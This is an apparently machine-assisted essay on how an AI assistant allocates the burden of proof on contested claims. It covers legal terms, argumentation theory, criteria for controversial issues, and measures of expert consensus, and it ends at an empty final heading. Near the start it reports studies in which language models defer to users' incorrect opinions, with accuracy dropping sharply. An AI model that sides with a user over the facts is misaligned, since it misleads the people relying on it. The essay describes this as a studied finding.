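# How an AI assistant should allocate the burden of proof on contested claims

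## What a burden of proof is and why an assistant cannot avoid setting one

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim, together with the rule that listeners do not accept the claim if the support falls short. In criminal courts, for example, the prosecution must prove guilt, and the defendant does not have to prove anything. Ordinary arguments also have a burden of proof, including those with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The burden matters most for contested claims, meaning those that a noticeable number of people deny, whether or not the evidence is divided.

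Suppose a user writes, "People get less done when they work from home." The assistant can ask for evidence, supply evidence against the claim, report both sides, or agree.

Suppose a user says that people get less done when they work from home. If the assistant asks "What makes you think so?", it puts the burden on the user, and the claim remains unsupported if the user has no reasons to give. If it answers with studies of steady or rising output, it has to defend its own position, and if the studies turn out to be weak, it has not refuted the user's claim. If it says "some researchers find a drop and others find none", it asks both sides for reasons and implies that neither has given enough, which is a judgement about the evidence that can be wrong. If it says "Yes, there are more distractions at home", the user no longer has to defend the claim. Someone who disagrees would have to object,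 but no such person is present in a private chat. Even changing the subject has an effect, since the user leaves with the belief they brought.

Current models lean towards agreeing with the user, and the user's phrasing affects how far. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 openly available language models for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user over the facts, using about 42,000 factual questions. The models saw each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one. Accuracy fell furthest, from 0.57 with no opinion to 0.28, when the user presented a wrong opinion as one shared with the model ("we think the answer is X"). Opinions voiced hesitantly had the least influence. Each question had a single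 checkable answer, so the experiment measured deference on settled facts, not on contested claims. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better, and the effect may be smaller in the strongest commercial assistants.

The grammar of a claim can also affect the burden of proof. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when users made a statement than when they asked a question. Similarly, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes from earlier research that agreement is the preferred response to an assessment in human conversation. So an assistant may apply a different burden to "people get less done at home" than to "do people get less done at home?", even though no one decided that it should.

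### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Anglo-American law. Other traditions divide the subject differently, and no approach to proof is common to all legal systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* points out.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of production | The duty to offer some evidence before a question needs an answer at all | A tenant who wants the landlord to look for a leak must at least point to a damp patch. |
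| Burden of persuasion | The risk of losing if the evidence, once weighed, does not reach the required level | A teenager asks to borrow the car; if the parents remain unsure, the car stays in the garage. |
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be for a claim to count as established | A rumour is reason enough to try a new café, but not to accuse a colleague of theft. |
| Presumption | A position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it | A shopper takes the price on the shelf to be the price at the till. |
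| Default | What an assistant does when neither the evidence nor an instruction settles the matter | A barista who hears only "a coffee, please" makes a medium one. |
| Prior | The probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand | Before opening the curtains, someone in Madrid in July thinks rain unlikely. |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false | If the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy mornings and 30% of dry ones, a wet pavement has a ratio of 3 in favour of rain. |

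*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) illustrates the burden of persuasion with an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A owns a property and wants M to invest in it, but B is against the idea. M will invest only after learning that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, A loses and B wins without having to argue. Wigmore called A's risk of losing this way the "risk of nonpersuasion". B still cannot count on winning by staying silent, because B does not know how strong an argument M needs, and a weak one might be enough.

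In the next part of Walton and Macagno's example, A cites a town planner who expects property values in the area to rise. B objects that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A replies that many other experts agree. The duty to produce the next reason, which Walton and Macagno call a local burden, passes back and forth. The global burden, which is to convince M that the investment will pay, stays with A throughout. The two are easy to confuse in a long chat. A user who has answered one of the assistant's objections has met a local burden, and may feel that the original claim is now established even though it may still need much more support.

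Ross illustrates standards of proof in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* with the example of a sometimes unreliable friend who has promised to come for a beer at seven. You could think it more likely than not that the friend will turn up, which meets the standard for most civil cases, and still have reasonable doubts, which would prevent a criminal conviction. For an assistant, the equivalent of a standard of proof is its assertion threshold, the probability above which it states a claim as fact.

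A presumption is an instruction about how to proceed, though people often confuse it with a prior, which is a degree of belief. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) gives the example of a private law rule that presumes a person dead once they have been missing for long enough. A court that applies this rule acts as if the person were dead, whatever odds the judge would privately give. Likewise, jurors who presume a defendant innocent need not believe that most defendants are innocent.

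"Default" is the broadest of these words. OpenAI uses it in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and users and developers can override many of the defaults there. A default for contested claims might include a presumption, for instance that official statistics are correct until someone gives a reason to doubt them.

### What different fields use burdens for

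Courts need burdens of proof to reach decisions. Ross writes that a court "cannot end its work with a 'maybe'", since a child at risk either stays with the family or leaves it. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, the burden of proof determines which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. Each party usually has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. The standard of proof then determines how mistakes are divided between the two sides. With a stricter standard, courts convict fewer innocent people but let more guilty people go free.

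Argumentation theorists use burdens of proof to judge whether a discussion is going as it should. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only has to raise doubts. An assistant opens a dissent if it asks for evidence about home working, and a dispute if it answers with contrary studies. Burdens also help theorists diagnose the argument from ignorance, the inference that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. In a computer model of argument that Walton and Macagno describe, the burden of proof filters out claims for which a side can find no support and determines when the argument is over and who has won. Some kinds of conversation, such as haggling over a price, have no global burden of proof because neither side is trying to prove anything.

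Scientists use a burden of proof to avoid mistaking chance patterns for discoveries. In a standard significance test, the researcher starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that a treatment has no effect or that two quantities are unrelated, and rejects it only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely if it were true. The burden therefore falls on whoever proposes an effect. If the researcher can't reject the null hypothesis, that doesn't prove it is true, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

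Journalists have to decide what to publish and how to present disagreements. An editor who wants a second source before running an accusation places a burden of production on the reporter. Deciding how to present a disagreement is harder. Quoting both camps protects a reporter from accusations of taking sides, but when the evidence favours one camp, it leads to false balance, where two positions are presented as equally supported when they are not.

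### How an assistant differs from a judge

Some court rules solve problems that an assistant does not have. A civil court has to find for one party, but an assistant can write that the evidence is too thin to say, or that a claim is about 70% likely to be true. Legal philosophers disagree about whether trials should end only in guilty or not guilty, and Ross devotes a section of the book to the question. An assistant's freedom to withhold a verdict makes the burden of proof less important but does not remove it. A user who is deciding whether to let staff work from home will still have to turn "70%" into a yes or a no, and the wording around the number will influence which they choose.

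A judge also rules on other people's claims, while an assistant often makes the claim itself. If a user asks whether people get less done when they work at home, the assistant makes the first claim, so it has the burden under the ordinary rule that whoever asserts must prove. If the user makes the claim, the assistant may take two of Wigmore's three roles, arguing against the user like B and then deciding like M whether the user has argued well enough, which no court would let one person do. The people who actually disagree with the user are usually not in the conversation.

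A judge who misplaces a burden of proof does most of the damage in one case, but a widely used model repeats the mistake whenever the subject comes up. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic says it expects more and more human thinking to pass through AI systems, and it asks Claude to take special care to strengthen that thinking and not degrade it. An assistant's users also include people on both sides of most disputes, which is a reason to prefer rules that either side could accept before knowing whom the rules will favour.

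Finally, an assistant can look for evidence itself, whereas judges in Anglo-American trials depend largely on what the parties produce. An assistant with a search tool can check a claim about home working in seconds, so "you have not given a source" is a weaker reply from an assistant than from a judge. The burden of production returns to the user when the assistant cannot get the evidence, for example when the claim is about output at the user's own firm.

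### Whether burdens settle anything

Some philosophers regard talk of burdens as useless. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked how to tell which side has the burden of proof, Heck (2013) replied, "The other guy has the burden of proof", and meant it seriously. Heck knows of no reasonable way to tell who ought to have it, and is not sure what would follow if somebody did. An opponent's failure to refute a view is no good reason to believe it. Gaskins, a critic whom Walton and Macagno discuss, went further and described burden-shifting as a way for skilful advocates to use ignorance to win, by arguing "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

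An assistant could instead weigh the evidence without setting a burden of proof. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, present a Bayesian theory of argument strength, which treats beliefs as probabilities and counts an argument as strong to the extent that it should change the probability of its conclusion. Even an argument from ignorance can be strong or weak, depending on its content. "Nobody has found a side effect" is a good argument after several large trials but a worthless one if nobody has looked. Walton and Macagno report that Hahn and Oaksford also object that theorists were too hasty in carrying the burden of proof over from law to everyday conversation. A court has to act, but people in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident, and they don't need a threshold of evidence for that.

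This seems right for much of what an assistant does. When evidence is plentiful and there is time to examine it, an assistant that weighs it well and reports the result has little need to ask who owed reasons to whom. But weighing the evidence does not always yield an answer. Walton and Macagno cite a 1994 reply to Gaskins by the evidence scholar Ronald Allen, who argued that litigation inherently involves deciding under uncertainty, and that burdens and standards, which everyone knows in advance, make this orderly and fair. *Presumptions and Obligations* likewise holds that presumption rules are most naturally read as guides to action. Giving an answer is also an action, and an assistant has to give one even when the evidence is evenly balanced, missing or only partly examined.

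Two equally good studies of home working may disagree, and the assistant still has to choose between opening with "there is no clear effect" and opening with "output may fall". A user may also want help with a public review accusing a small local firm of cheating its customers, when a search finds no evidence either way. The assistant then has only its prior, which does not settle whether to write the accusation as fact. Time is also limited. A couple leaving home with a 50% forecast of rain cannot wait for a better forecast, and they take the umbrella because carrying it is less trouble than getting soaked. An assistant that answers within seconds likewise has to stop searching at some point, and it needs a way to treat the claims it has not finished checking.

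A Bayesian can describe all of these cases without the word "burden", by assigning a loss to each kind of mistake and choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss. But somebody has to choose the losses and the priors, and those choices, like a burden of proof, determine which side prevails when the evidence is thin.

Heck's complaint still limits what an assistant may conclude. If the user cannot support the claim about home working and a search finds no support for it either, the assistant has grounds not to state it as fact, but it would need evidence of its own to write that the claim is false.

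## First step: sorting the claim and finding out whether it is really in dispute

A single question often contains several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. Suppose a user asks, "Since raising the minimum wage destroys jobs, should we abolish it?" A good answer has to address at least six kinds of claims, and no single kind of evidence can support them all.

| Kind of claim | Example from the minimum wage question | What would help to settle it |
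|---|---|---|
| Matter of fact | Two in every hundred workers earn the minimum. | Official pay statistics |
| Causal claim | Raising the minimum wage reduces employment. | Comparisons of similar places with and without a rise |
| Forecast | Employment would grow if the government abolished it. | Causal evidence, plus assumptions about the future |
| Definition | A cut in hours counts as a destroyed job. | Agreement on how to use the word |
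| Value | Higher pay for many is worth some lost jobs for a few. | Moral argument |
| Policy | The government should abolish the minimum wage. | All of the above, and a comparison with the alternatives |

### The premise inside the question

The word "since" presents the job losses as something everyone already accepts. They are an embedded premise, a claim that a speaker takes for granted while asking about something else. One way to find embedded premises is to answer the question both yes and no, and see what both answers accept. "Yes, abolish it" and "No, keep it, because low earners need the money" both leave the claim about job losses unchallenged. Words such as "given that", "why", "stop" and "admit" often introduce such premises, as in "Why won't economists admit that it destroys jobs?"

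The premise in this example is too general because it covers every rise in the minimum wage, including a small one in a city where most employers already pay more. A large rise may well reduce employment. In *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage*, the US Congressional Budget Office (2019) gave a middle estimate of 1.3 million jobs lost if the minimum rose from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 2025, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. The assistant should correct the premise before it discusses what should be done.

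Even an accurate premise would not answer the question. Studies of raising the minimum wage are weak evidence about removing it, because many employers might keep paying roughly what they pay now. It is also odd to count someone as harmed if their week falls from 40 hours to 36 at a higher hourly rate, since they may take home more money. And a government worried about jobs could freeze the minimum or set a lower rate for teenagers instead of removing it.

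The Budget Office also expected the $15 minimum to raise the pay of 17 million workers. Two people could accept all of its figures and still disagree about the increase. One might support it because 17 million people gain, while the other opposes it because losing a job hurts far more than a modest pay rise helps. Another employment study would not end their disagreement, which is about values. The assistant can tell the user what the estimates are, how uncertain they are, and which policy each priority supports.

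### Whether facts and values come apart

Some philosophers deny that anyone can separate facts from values this neatly. Hilary Putnam (2002) argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* that a word like "cruel" describes and evaluates at once, and that no purely factual part remains if you take the evaluation away. "Destroys jobs" also does both to some extent. Even statistics involve choices, such as the decision to count a person who works one hour a week as employed. Similarly, Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge how bad a mistake would be.

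A defender of sorting can accept all this. Putnam thought the distinction useful for some purposes, and objected to the idea that every statement must fall wholly on one side of it. An assistant needs only a description that both sides of a dispute can accept. Supporters and opponents of the minimum wage can agree that teenage employment fell by 2%, even if they would characterize the fall differently. This method works less well when the two sides disagree about what to measure, and the assistant should then tell the user which measure it has chosen and why.

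Researchers who study assistants can mis-sort claims too. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six language models 160 prompts to see how far the models follow a user's stated beliefs. They listed the human causes of climate change under "opinion-based topics", together with abortion and the greatest philosopher in history, and put the role of DNA under factual topics. But the cause of recent warming is as much a matter of fact as the function of DNA. People simply argue about it more. (The models adapted their answers to the prompt even on the factual topics.)

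The opposite mistake is to treat every value claim as a matter of taste. "Slavery was wrong" is a value claim, but an assistant has no reason to present it as an open question. So an assistant can't tell from the kind of claim alone whether it should give one answer or several.

### Three criteria for a controversial issue

Teachers face a similar choice. They can teach an issue directively, by trying to persuade students that a claim is true or false, or non-directively, by helping students understand the competing views without trying to persuade them of any. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about which issues call for the non-directive approach, that is, which issues to teach as controversial.

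Charles Bailey proposed what others call the behavioural criterion, which makes an issue controversial if a number of people disagree about it. It has some appeal, since students will meet these disagreements outside school anyway. The usual objection is that it counts too many issues as controversial. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, points out that it would make the Holocaust controversial because a small number of people deny that it happened. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, mentions a real case from 2014 in which a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had really occurred. The criterion also excludes some questions that have several defensible answers but, as the philosopher Michael Hand noted, are too remote from daily life for anyone to argue about.

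In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed an epistemic criterion, under which an issue is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Hand is now its best-known defender. He starts from the premise that the purpose of education is to equip students to think and act rationally. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives students the impression that they should base their beliefs on consensus and not on evidence. An assistant that answers every disputed question with "views differ" could give its users the same impression.

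According to the political criterion, a moral question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, do not settle it. Hand objects that these values limit what a state may force people to do, whereas teaching is closer to advice. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a guide to Hand's work, gives the example of healthy eating. The state should not dictate anyone's diet, but schools can reasonably encourage children to eat well. Public values also change. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) gives the example of divorce, which would once have counted as clearly wrong under the political criterion, later as controversial, and now as clearly permissible.

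### Who decides what is reasonable

A weakness of the epistemic criterion is that someone has to decide which views are contrary to reason. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed at a given time. Bertucio replies that people share no such standards in moral debates. Anyone who declares a moral question closed is then only stating a preference, and the majority or the loudest group decides what counts as controversial. If so, the epistemic criterion becomes the same as the behavioural one. Hand answered that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good ones. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with the debates over abortion, euthanasia and torture.

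Hand's use of the criterion shows how much depends on the person applying it. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand considered several arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should not treat the question as controversial. Many people who agree with the conclusion might hesitate to let every teacher settle moral questions this way. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) warns that teachers may misjudge controversial moral standards as uncontroversial. Hand has since replied, in *Directing moral inquiry*, that it is not unreasonable to expect teachers to tell the two apart. The same expectation may be more demanding for an assistant with millions of users.

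Bertucio's objection is much weaker for empirical claims, as Bertucio more or less accepts, because better instruments and experiments settle scientific questions over time. The line between open and closed questions also need not be sharp. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that teachers should encourage as much confidence in a claim as the evidence supports, and an assistant can do the same. If a claim is as likely as not to be true, teachers would say so, and they would stay neutral only when nobody can say where the balance of probability lies.

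Practitioners don't seem to rely on any one criterion. In *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy*, Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau (2026) used group discussions to ask 23 people who train teachers in Germany which views on tackling climate change belong in a classroom. The participants gave a mixture of reasons that varied with the context.

### Evolution, vaccine safety and abortion

Many people reject evolution. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of US adults agreed that humans have evolved over time, compared with 98% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Evolution is therefore controversial by the behavioural criterion but not by the epistemic one, because the fossil and genetic evidence leaves no reasonable case against common ancestry. The political criterion covers moral questions and does not apply here, because public values have no bearing on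 whether humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor. Some liberal philosophers extend it by asking schools to rely only on what all citizens who accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation could accept. A creationist can be such a citizen, and Tillson argues that a school under this rule would have to leave out things students need to know. Biology does not settle the separate question of whether a god set evolution going.

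An assistant has to separate the claims within "Are vaccines safe?" before it can apply a criterion to them. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is contested, but the evidence against it is strong. Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism among those who had the vaccine. The claim that vaccines never cause serious harm is false, since some have rare and well-documented side effects. "Safe enough" adds a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and whether schools should require vaccination is a policy question on which liberal values give reasons for both sides. An assistant would be wrong about some of these claims if it treated the whole topic as settled, but it would mislead parents about autism if it treated everything as open.

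The morality of abortion is controversial by all three criteria, though less clearly by the political one. People disagree about it, and Anders and Shudak count it as an issue on which careful reasoning leads to contrary positions. Both camps also appeal to public values, one to a woman's liberty and the other to equal protection for the fetus. The law is a poor guide here. In 2016 Anders and Shudak could list abortion among the rights protected by the US constitution, but in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that it is not one. Nobody would conclude that the answer to the moral question changed between those years. The abortion debate also contains factual claims, such as the claim that abortion causes breast cancer, which large studies have contradicted.

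These cases suggest different uses for the criteria. An assistant can count disagreement to find out which claims are contested, and so where a user is likely to want reasons. Whether the assistant should give one answer depends on the evidence and arguments, as Dearden and Hand hold. Public values matter most when the question is what a government may force people to do.

Dearden also distinguished four sources of controversy. People may lack the evidence to settle an issue, give different weights to the same considerations, disagree about which considerations are relevant, or start from different worldviews. A search engine can help with missing evidence but not much with the rest. The dispute over how many jobs are lost to a minimum wage is mostly about missing evidence. The dispute over the moral status of a fetus involves different worldviews and disagreement about what is relevant,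 so more studies are unlikely to resolve it.

### Measuring agreement among experts

An assistant can rarely examine all the evidence on a scientific question itself, so it will often rely on expert opinion. Anders and Shudak define an issue as suitably controversial if it matters in students' lives and the relevant experts dispute it. There are three common ways to find out whether experts disagree.

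The most direct way to find out what experts think is to ask them. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, invited 10,257 earth scientists to take a short survey, and 3,146 replied. Of these, 82% agreed that human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climate specialists who mostly published on climate change, the figure was 97%, but there were only 77 of them. The result therefore depends on who counts as an expert and on how the question is worded. For example, a scientist who thinks humans caused a third of the warming could call that "significant".

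Counting papers avoids the problem of low response rates. Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, had volunteers rate the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011. About 66% took no position on the cause of warming, 33% endorsed human causation and under 1% rejected it. The well-known 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position, though people often misquote it as the share of all scientists or all papers.

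*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) examined a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012. Of the 2,718 that were relevant, four were sceptical. The consensus is 99.9% if papers that take no position count as agreement, and 99.5% if they are excluded. The choice makes little difference here, but it could decide the result on a less settled subject. Silence is hard to interpret because scientists seldom restate what their field takes for granted, but they also say nothing about questions they have not studied. Counting papers also gives prolific authors more weight.

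Assessment reports take more work but are more informative. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the whole literature, called human influence on warming unequivocal but expressed low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones. An assistant that knew only that "97% of scientists agree" might be just as certain about cyclones. But assessments appear years apart, and governments approve the panel's summaries line by line. An official body can also depart from the research. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although large studies such as the Danish one had found no link.

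A layperson or an assistant does better on average by following a well-tested consensus than by siding with the dissenters, even though experts can agree and be wrong, as most geologists were before they accepted plate tectonics. But the consensus covers only the claim that the experts studied. Enzmann and colleagues treat the human causes of climate change as settled and the choice between responses, such as carbon pricing and sea defences, as open to debate. Climate scientists can estimate what each response would achieve, but they have no special authority on how much today's taxpayers owe to people born in 2100.

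## Second step: deciding which side owes reasons

Once an assistant knows which claim is in dispute, it has to work out who should give reasons. Suppose a user writes, "Our town should lower the speed limit from 30 mph to 20, because it would make the streets safer." Four common rules for placing the burden of proof conflict here. Two put it on the user, because the user made the claim and wants the change. The other two put it on anyone who objects, because it is unsurprising that slower cars hurt fewer people, and wrongly keeping the higher limit could lead to deaths.

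### Four rules for placing the burden

The best-known rule is that whoever makes a claim must prove it. Roman jurists had a version of it. The rule makes sense because making a claim takes much less work than checking one. Anyone can write in a few seconds that a vaccine contains microchips, and doctors would never finish if they had to disprove every such claim. The person making the claim also presumably has a reason for it and can state that reason.

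Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, includes a more careful version. The theory treats an argument as a joint attempt to resolve a difference of opinion, and under one of its ten rules, people who put forward a standpoint must defend it if asked. So the user doesn't owe reasons until somebody doubts that slower traffic is safer. If two people hold opposite standpoints, each has to defend their own. A speaker may refuse to defend a standpoint if the other person won't accept any common premises, or if the speaker has already defended it successfully against the same person from the same premises.

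One problem with this rule is that people can turn almost any denial into an assertion. "A lower limit would not make the streets safer" means much the same as "30 mph is as safe as 20". The rule also makes the burden depend on who spoke first. And some claims need no defence. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) gives the example of someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct. It would be odd to ask that person for evidence, but reasonable to ask anyone who disagrees for it.

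A second rule puts the burden on whoever challenges the existing position. Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, gave the classic defence of this rule in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He wrote that a position with a presumption in its favour "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", but that the presumption does not make the position more probable. He argued that change is not good in itself, so people who want a change should give reasons for it. He also warned defenders of the existing position not to forget their advantage, and compared those who do to troops who could hold a fortress but march out and lose in the open field. If they volunteer a weak proof, listeners may think their whole case rests on it.

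Whately's rule protects bad arrangements as well as good ones. When he published the book, slavery was still legal in most British colonies, so under his rule abolitionists would have had to give reasons first. The existing position can also be unclear. For example, a town may have a 30 mph limit when most towns in its region have already moved to 20.

According to a third rule, whoever makes the less plausible claim has to prove it. Most people would accept without proof that a neighbour keeps a dog, but would want evidence that the neighbour keeps a tiger. The rule saves time, and an improbable claim does need stronger evidence to become probable. But people disagree about what is plausible. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren struggled to persuade them that a bacterium was responsible. In 2005 the two shared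 a Nobel Prize for the discovery. An assistant that learns mostly from existing texts may rate a claim as implausible just because few people have written it down. It can also count the same doubt twice, by giving an unusual claim a low prior and then holding it to a stricter standard of proof.

The last rule puts the burden on whoever would cause more harm if they were wrong. Aijaz and colleagues illustrate it with a case adapted from the philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury. Your brother comes to clean the gutters, but his ladder is too short. Yours is long enough, but he wonders whether it is safe. A fall would be much worse than dirty gutters, so he should stay on the ground unless there is good evidence that the ladder is safe. Only someone who wants him to climb needs evidence. By contrast, suppose a driver who is late for an appointment reaches a fork in the road. A wrong turn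 would be equally bad in either direction, so neither choice needs more evidence than the other.

This rule is hard to apply when both mistakes cause harm. An opponent of the 20 mph limit might point to slower ambulances, and then whoever describes the more frightening outcome avoids the burden of proof. The rule also governs actions, not beliefs. As Aijaz and colleagues point out, your brother can stay off the ladder without believing it is unsafe. An assistant could therefore tell him not to climb until someone has checked the ladder, but it would need evidence to tell him the ladder is dangerous.

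### How the purpose of a conversation matters

None of these rules suits every conversation, because people talk for different purposes. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe (1995), in *Commitment in Dialogue*, distinguished several kinds of dialogue by their aims. Applied to the speed limit, the main ones look like this:

| Kind of dialogue | Example | Who owes reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | "I say 20 mph is safer. Try to change my mind." | Each speaker, for their own view |
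| Inquiry | "Let's find out whether crashes fell after other towns changed their limits." | Everyone, for each step |
| Deliberation | "Should our town lower the limit?" | Whoever proposes a course of action |
| Information-seeking | "What is the usual speed limit in Spanish towns?" | Whoever answers, if asked |
| Negotiation | "Help us agree which streets to include." | Nobody, because the aim is a deal |
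| Quarrel | "I'm furious about my speeding fine." | Nobody, in practice |

A conversation can change from one kind to another without warning. A user who asked for a fact may dispute the answer and then want to know what to do. Walton traced many fallacies to changes that one speaker had not noticed or agreed to. If the assistant starts asking for evidence that the camera was faulty while the user is still angry about the fine, it has moved to a different kind of conversation without the user.

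Current models already respond differently depending on the user's purpose. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared how models behave when a user asks them to argue for a position, poses a hypothetical, or asks for advice on a real decision. Every model argued for whichever side the user chose when asked to, regardless of its own leaning. When the user asked for advice on the same topics, the models followed the user's stated preference less, while their own leanings had as much influence as before. The researchers suspect that the higher stakes of a real decision explain the difference.

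Some difference between a speech and advice is reasonable, because someone who asks for a speech in favour of the 20 mph limit knows it will be one-sided, whereas someone who asks for advice wants to know the drawbacks. But a model that leans against the limit could also require stronger reasons from supporters than from opponents, and a user who sees only one answer has no way to notice this.

### Having reasons and giving them

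Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argued that people are too quick to give one side a heavier burden. In their view, an uneven burden is legitimate only under special conditions, such as those of the ladder. If people only want to know the truth, the burden should normally be even. For example, evidence that raises the probability that a lower limit is safer from 60% to 70% also reduces the probability that it isn't safer from 40% to 30%. Each side gains what the other loses, so there is no reason to require stronger evidence from one side than from the other.

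This seems to clash with the dinosaur example, where only the person who denies the extinction owes a reason. Aijaz and colleagues resolve the conflict by separating two duties. An attitudinal burden is the duty to have enough evidence for what you believe or do, and a dialectical burden is the duty to give that evidence to others in a discussion. They compare the evidence to a visa, which a foreign visitor must have throughout a stay in the United States but only has to show in certain places, such as an airport.

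Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury that attitudinal burdens are equal when truth is the only aim. Someone who believes that dinosaurs are extinct needs evidence as much as someone who doesn't, though the believer has plenty of it. Dialectical burdens are often unequal even then, because people have limited time and can skip the arguments for what everyone present already accepts. Aijaz and colleagues regard most of these unequal burdens as rules of thumb, like the rule that you should answer a question when asked. Speakers may break them for good reason, though institutions such as courts make some of them strict requirements.

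Only a dialectical burden can pass from one person to another. In one example, a drill sergeant insists that a soldier is not in pain. The soldier replies that a girder has just fallen on him, so the sergeant now owes a reason if he still disagrees. The soldier's attitudinal burden remains after he meets it, just as a visa requirement still applies to a visitor who has a visa.

An assistant needs adequate evidence for everything it states as fact, whoever raised the subject. It should give that evidence for claims where the user will want reasons, but it can leave it out for claims the user is unlikely to doubt.

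Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian theory leads to a more radical view of cases like the fork in the road. The driver should take whichever direction has more evidence in its favour, even if the difference is slight. No fixed amount of evidence is necessary, and Aijaz and colleagues expect that Hahn and Oaksford would conclude that there is no burden of proof at all, but leave the question open themselves. Even an assistant that only reports a probability may have to choose which five of a hundred pieces of evidence to mention.

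Together, these arguments favour treating facts and actions differently. On a matter of fact, the assistant should hold both sides to the same standard when it forms a view, then give reasons wherever the user is likely to disagree. When the question is what to do, a difference in harm or the difficulty of changing course can justify holding one side to a higher standard.

### How a burden passes between speakers

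Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton (2007) formalized this back-and-forth in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*. A computer can use the model to work out whether a claim is acceptable at any stage of a debate. The model divides an argument's premises into three types by who must support them. The person making the argument must support an ordinary premise unless the other side accepts it. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the person making the argument must support it. The opponent must support an exception, which is a circumstance that would defeat the argument.

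Suppose a town has tried a 20 mph limit on Mill Road for a year. Ana thinks it worked, but Ben is not convinced.

| Step | What happens | Who owes the next reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana claims that the limit made Mill Road safer. Ben doubts it. | Ana |
| 2 | Ana produces police records that show 12 crashes in the year before the change and 7 in the year after. | Ben |
| 3 | Ben asks whether the police recorded crashes in the same way in both years. This questions an assumption. | Ana |
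| 4 | Ana shows that the police used the same form and the same rules. | Ben |
| 5 | Ben suggests that there was less traffic because a nearby bridge was closed. This is an exception. | Ben |
| 6 | Ben produces traffic counts that show a fall of a third. | Ana |
| 7 | Ana produces measurements that show that drivers now go 5 mph slower on average, and argues that slower cars cause fewer injuries. | Ben |

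Ben gets very different results from steps 3 and 5, although he offers no evidence at either. His question about the records is enough to make Ana do some work, while his suggestion about the bridge achieves nothing until he supports it. At step 6 Ana's first argument fails, but Ben has not shown that the limit made no difference, and Ana is free to find a better argument. (Ben could also have objected that a drop from 12 crashes to 7 may well be chance.)

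Suppose Ben replies with evidence that drivers have overtaken cyclists more often since the change, which makes the road more dangerous. Each side then has one surviving argument, and the result depends on the standard of proof. Under a very weak standard in the model, any surviving argument is enough for Ana. Under a stricter one, her argument has to be stronger than Ben's. Under the strictest of the three, she loses because an argument against her claim survives.

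Carneades makes a dispute easier to follow, but its users have to decide which premises are assumptions and which are exceptions. If they had classed the traffic on the bridge as an assumption, Ana would have had to produce the traffic counts. An assistant makes the same choice whenever it decides whether to investigate a user's objection or ask the user to support it. Since it can often look up traffic counts faster than the user can, it should usually investigate.

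### When the user pushes back

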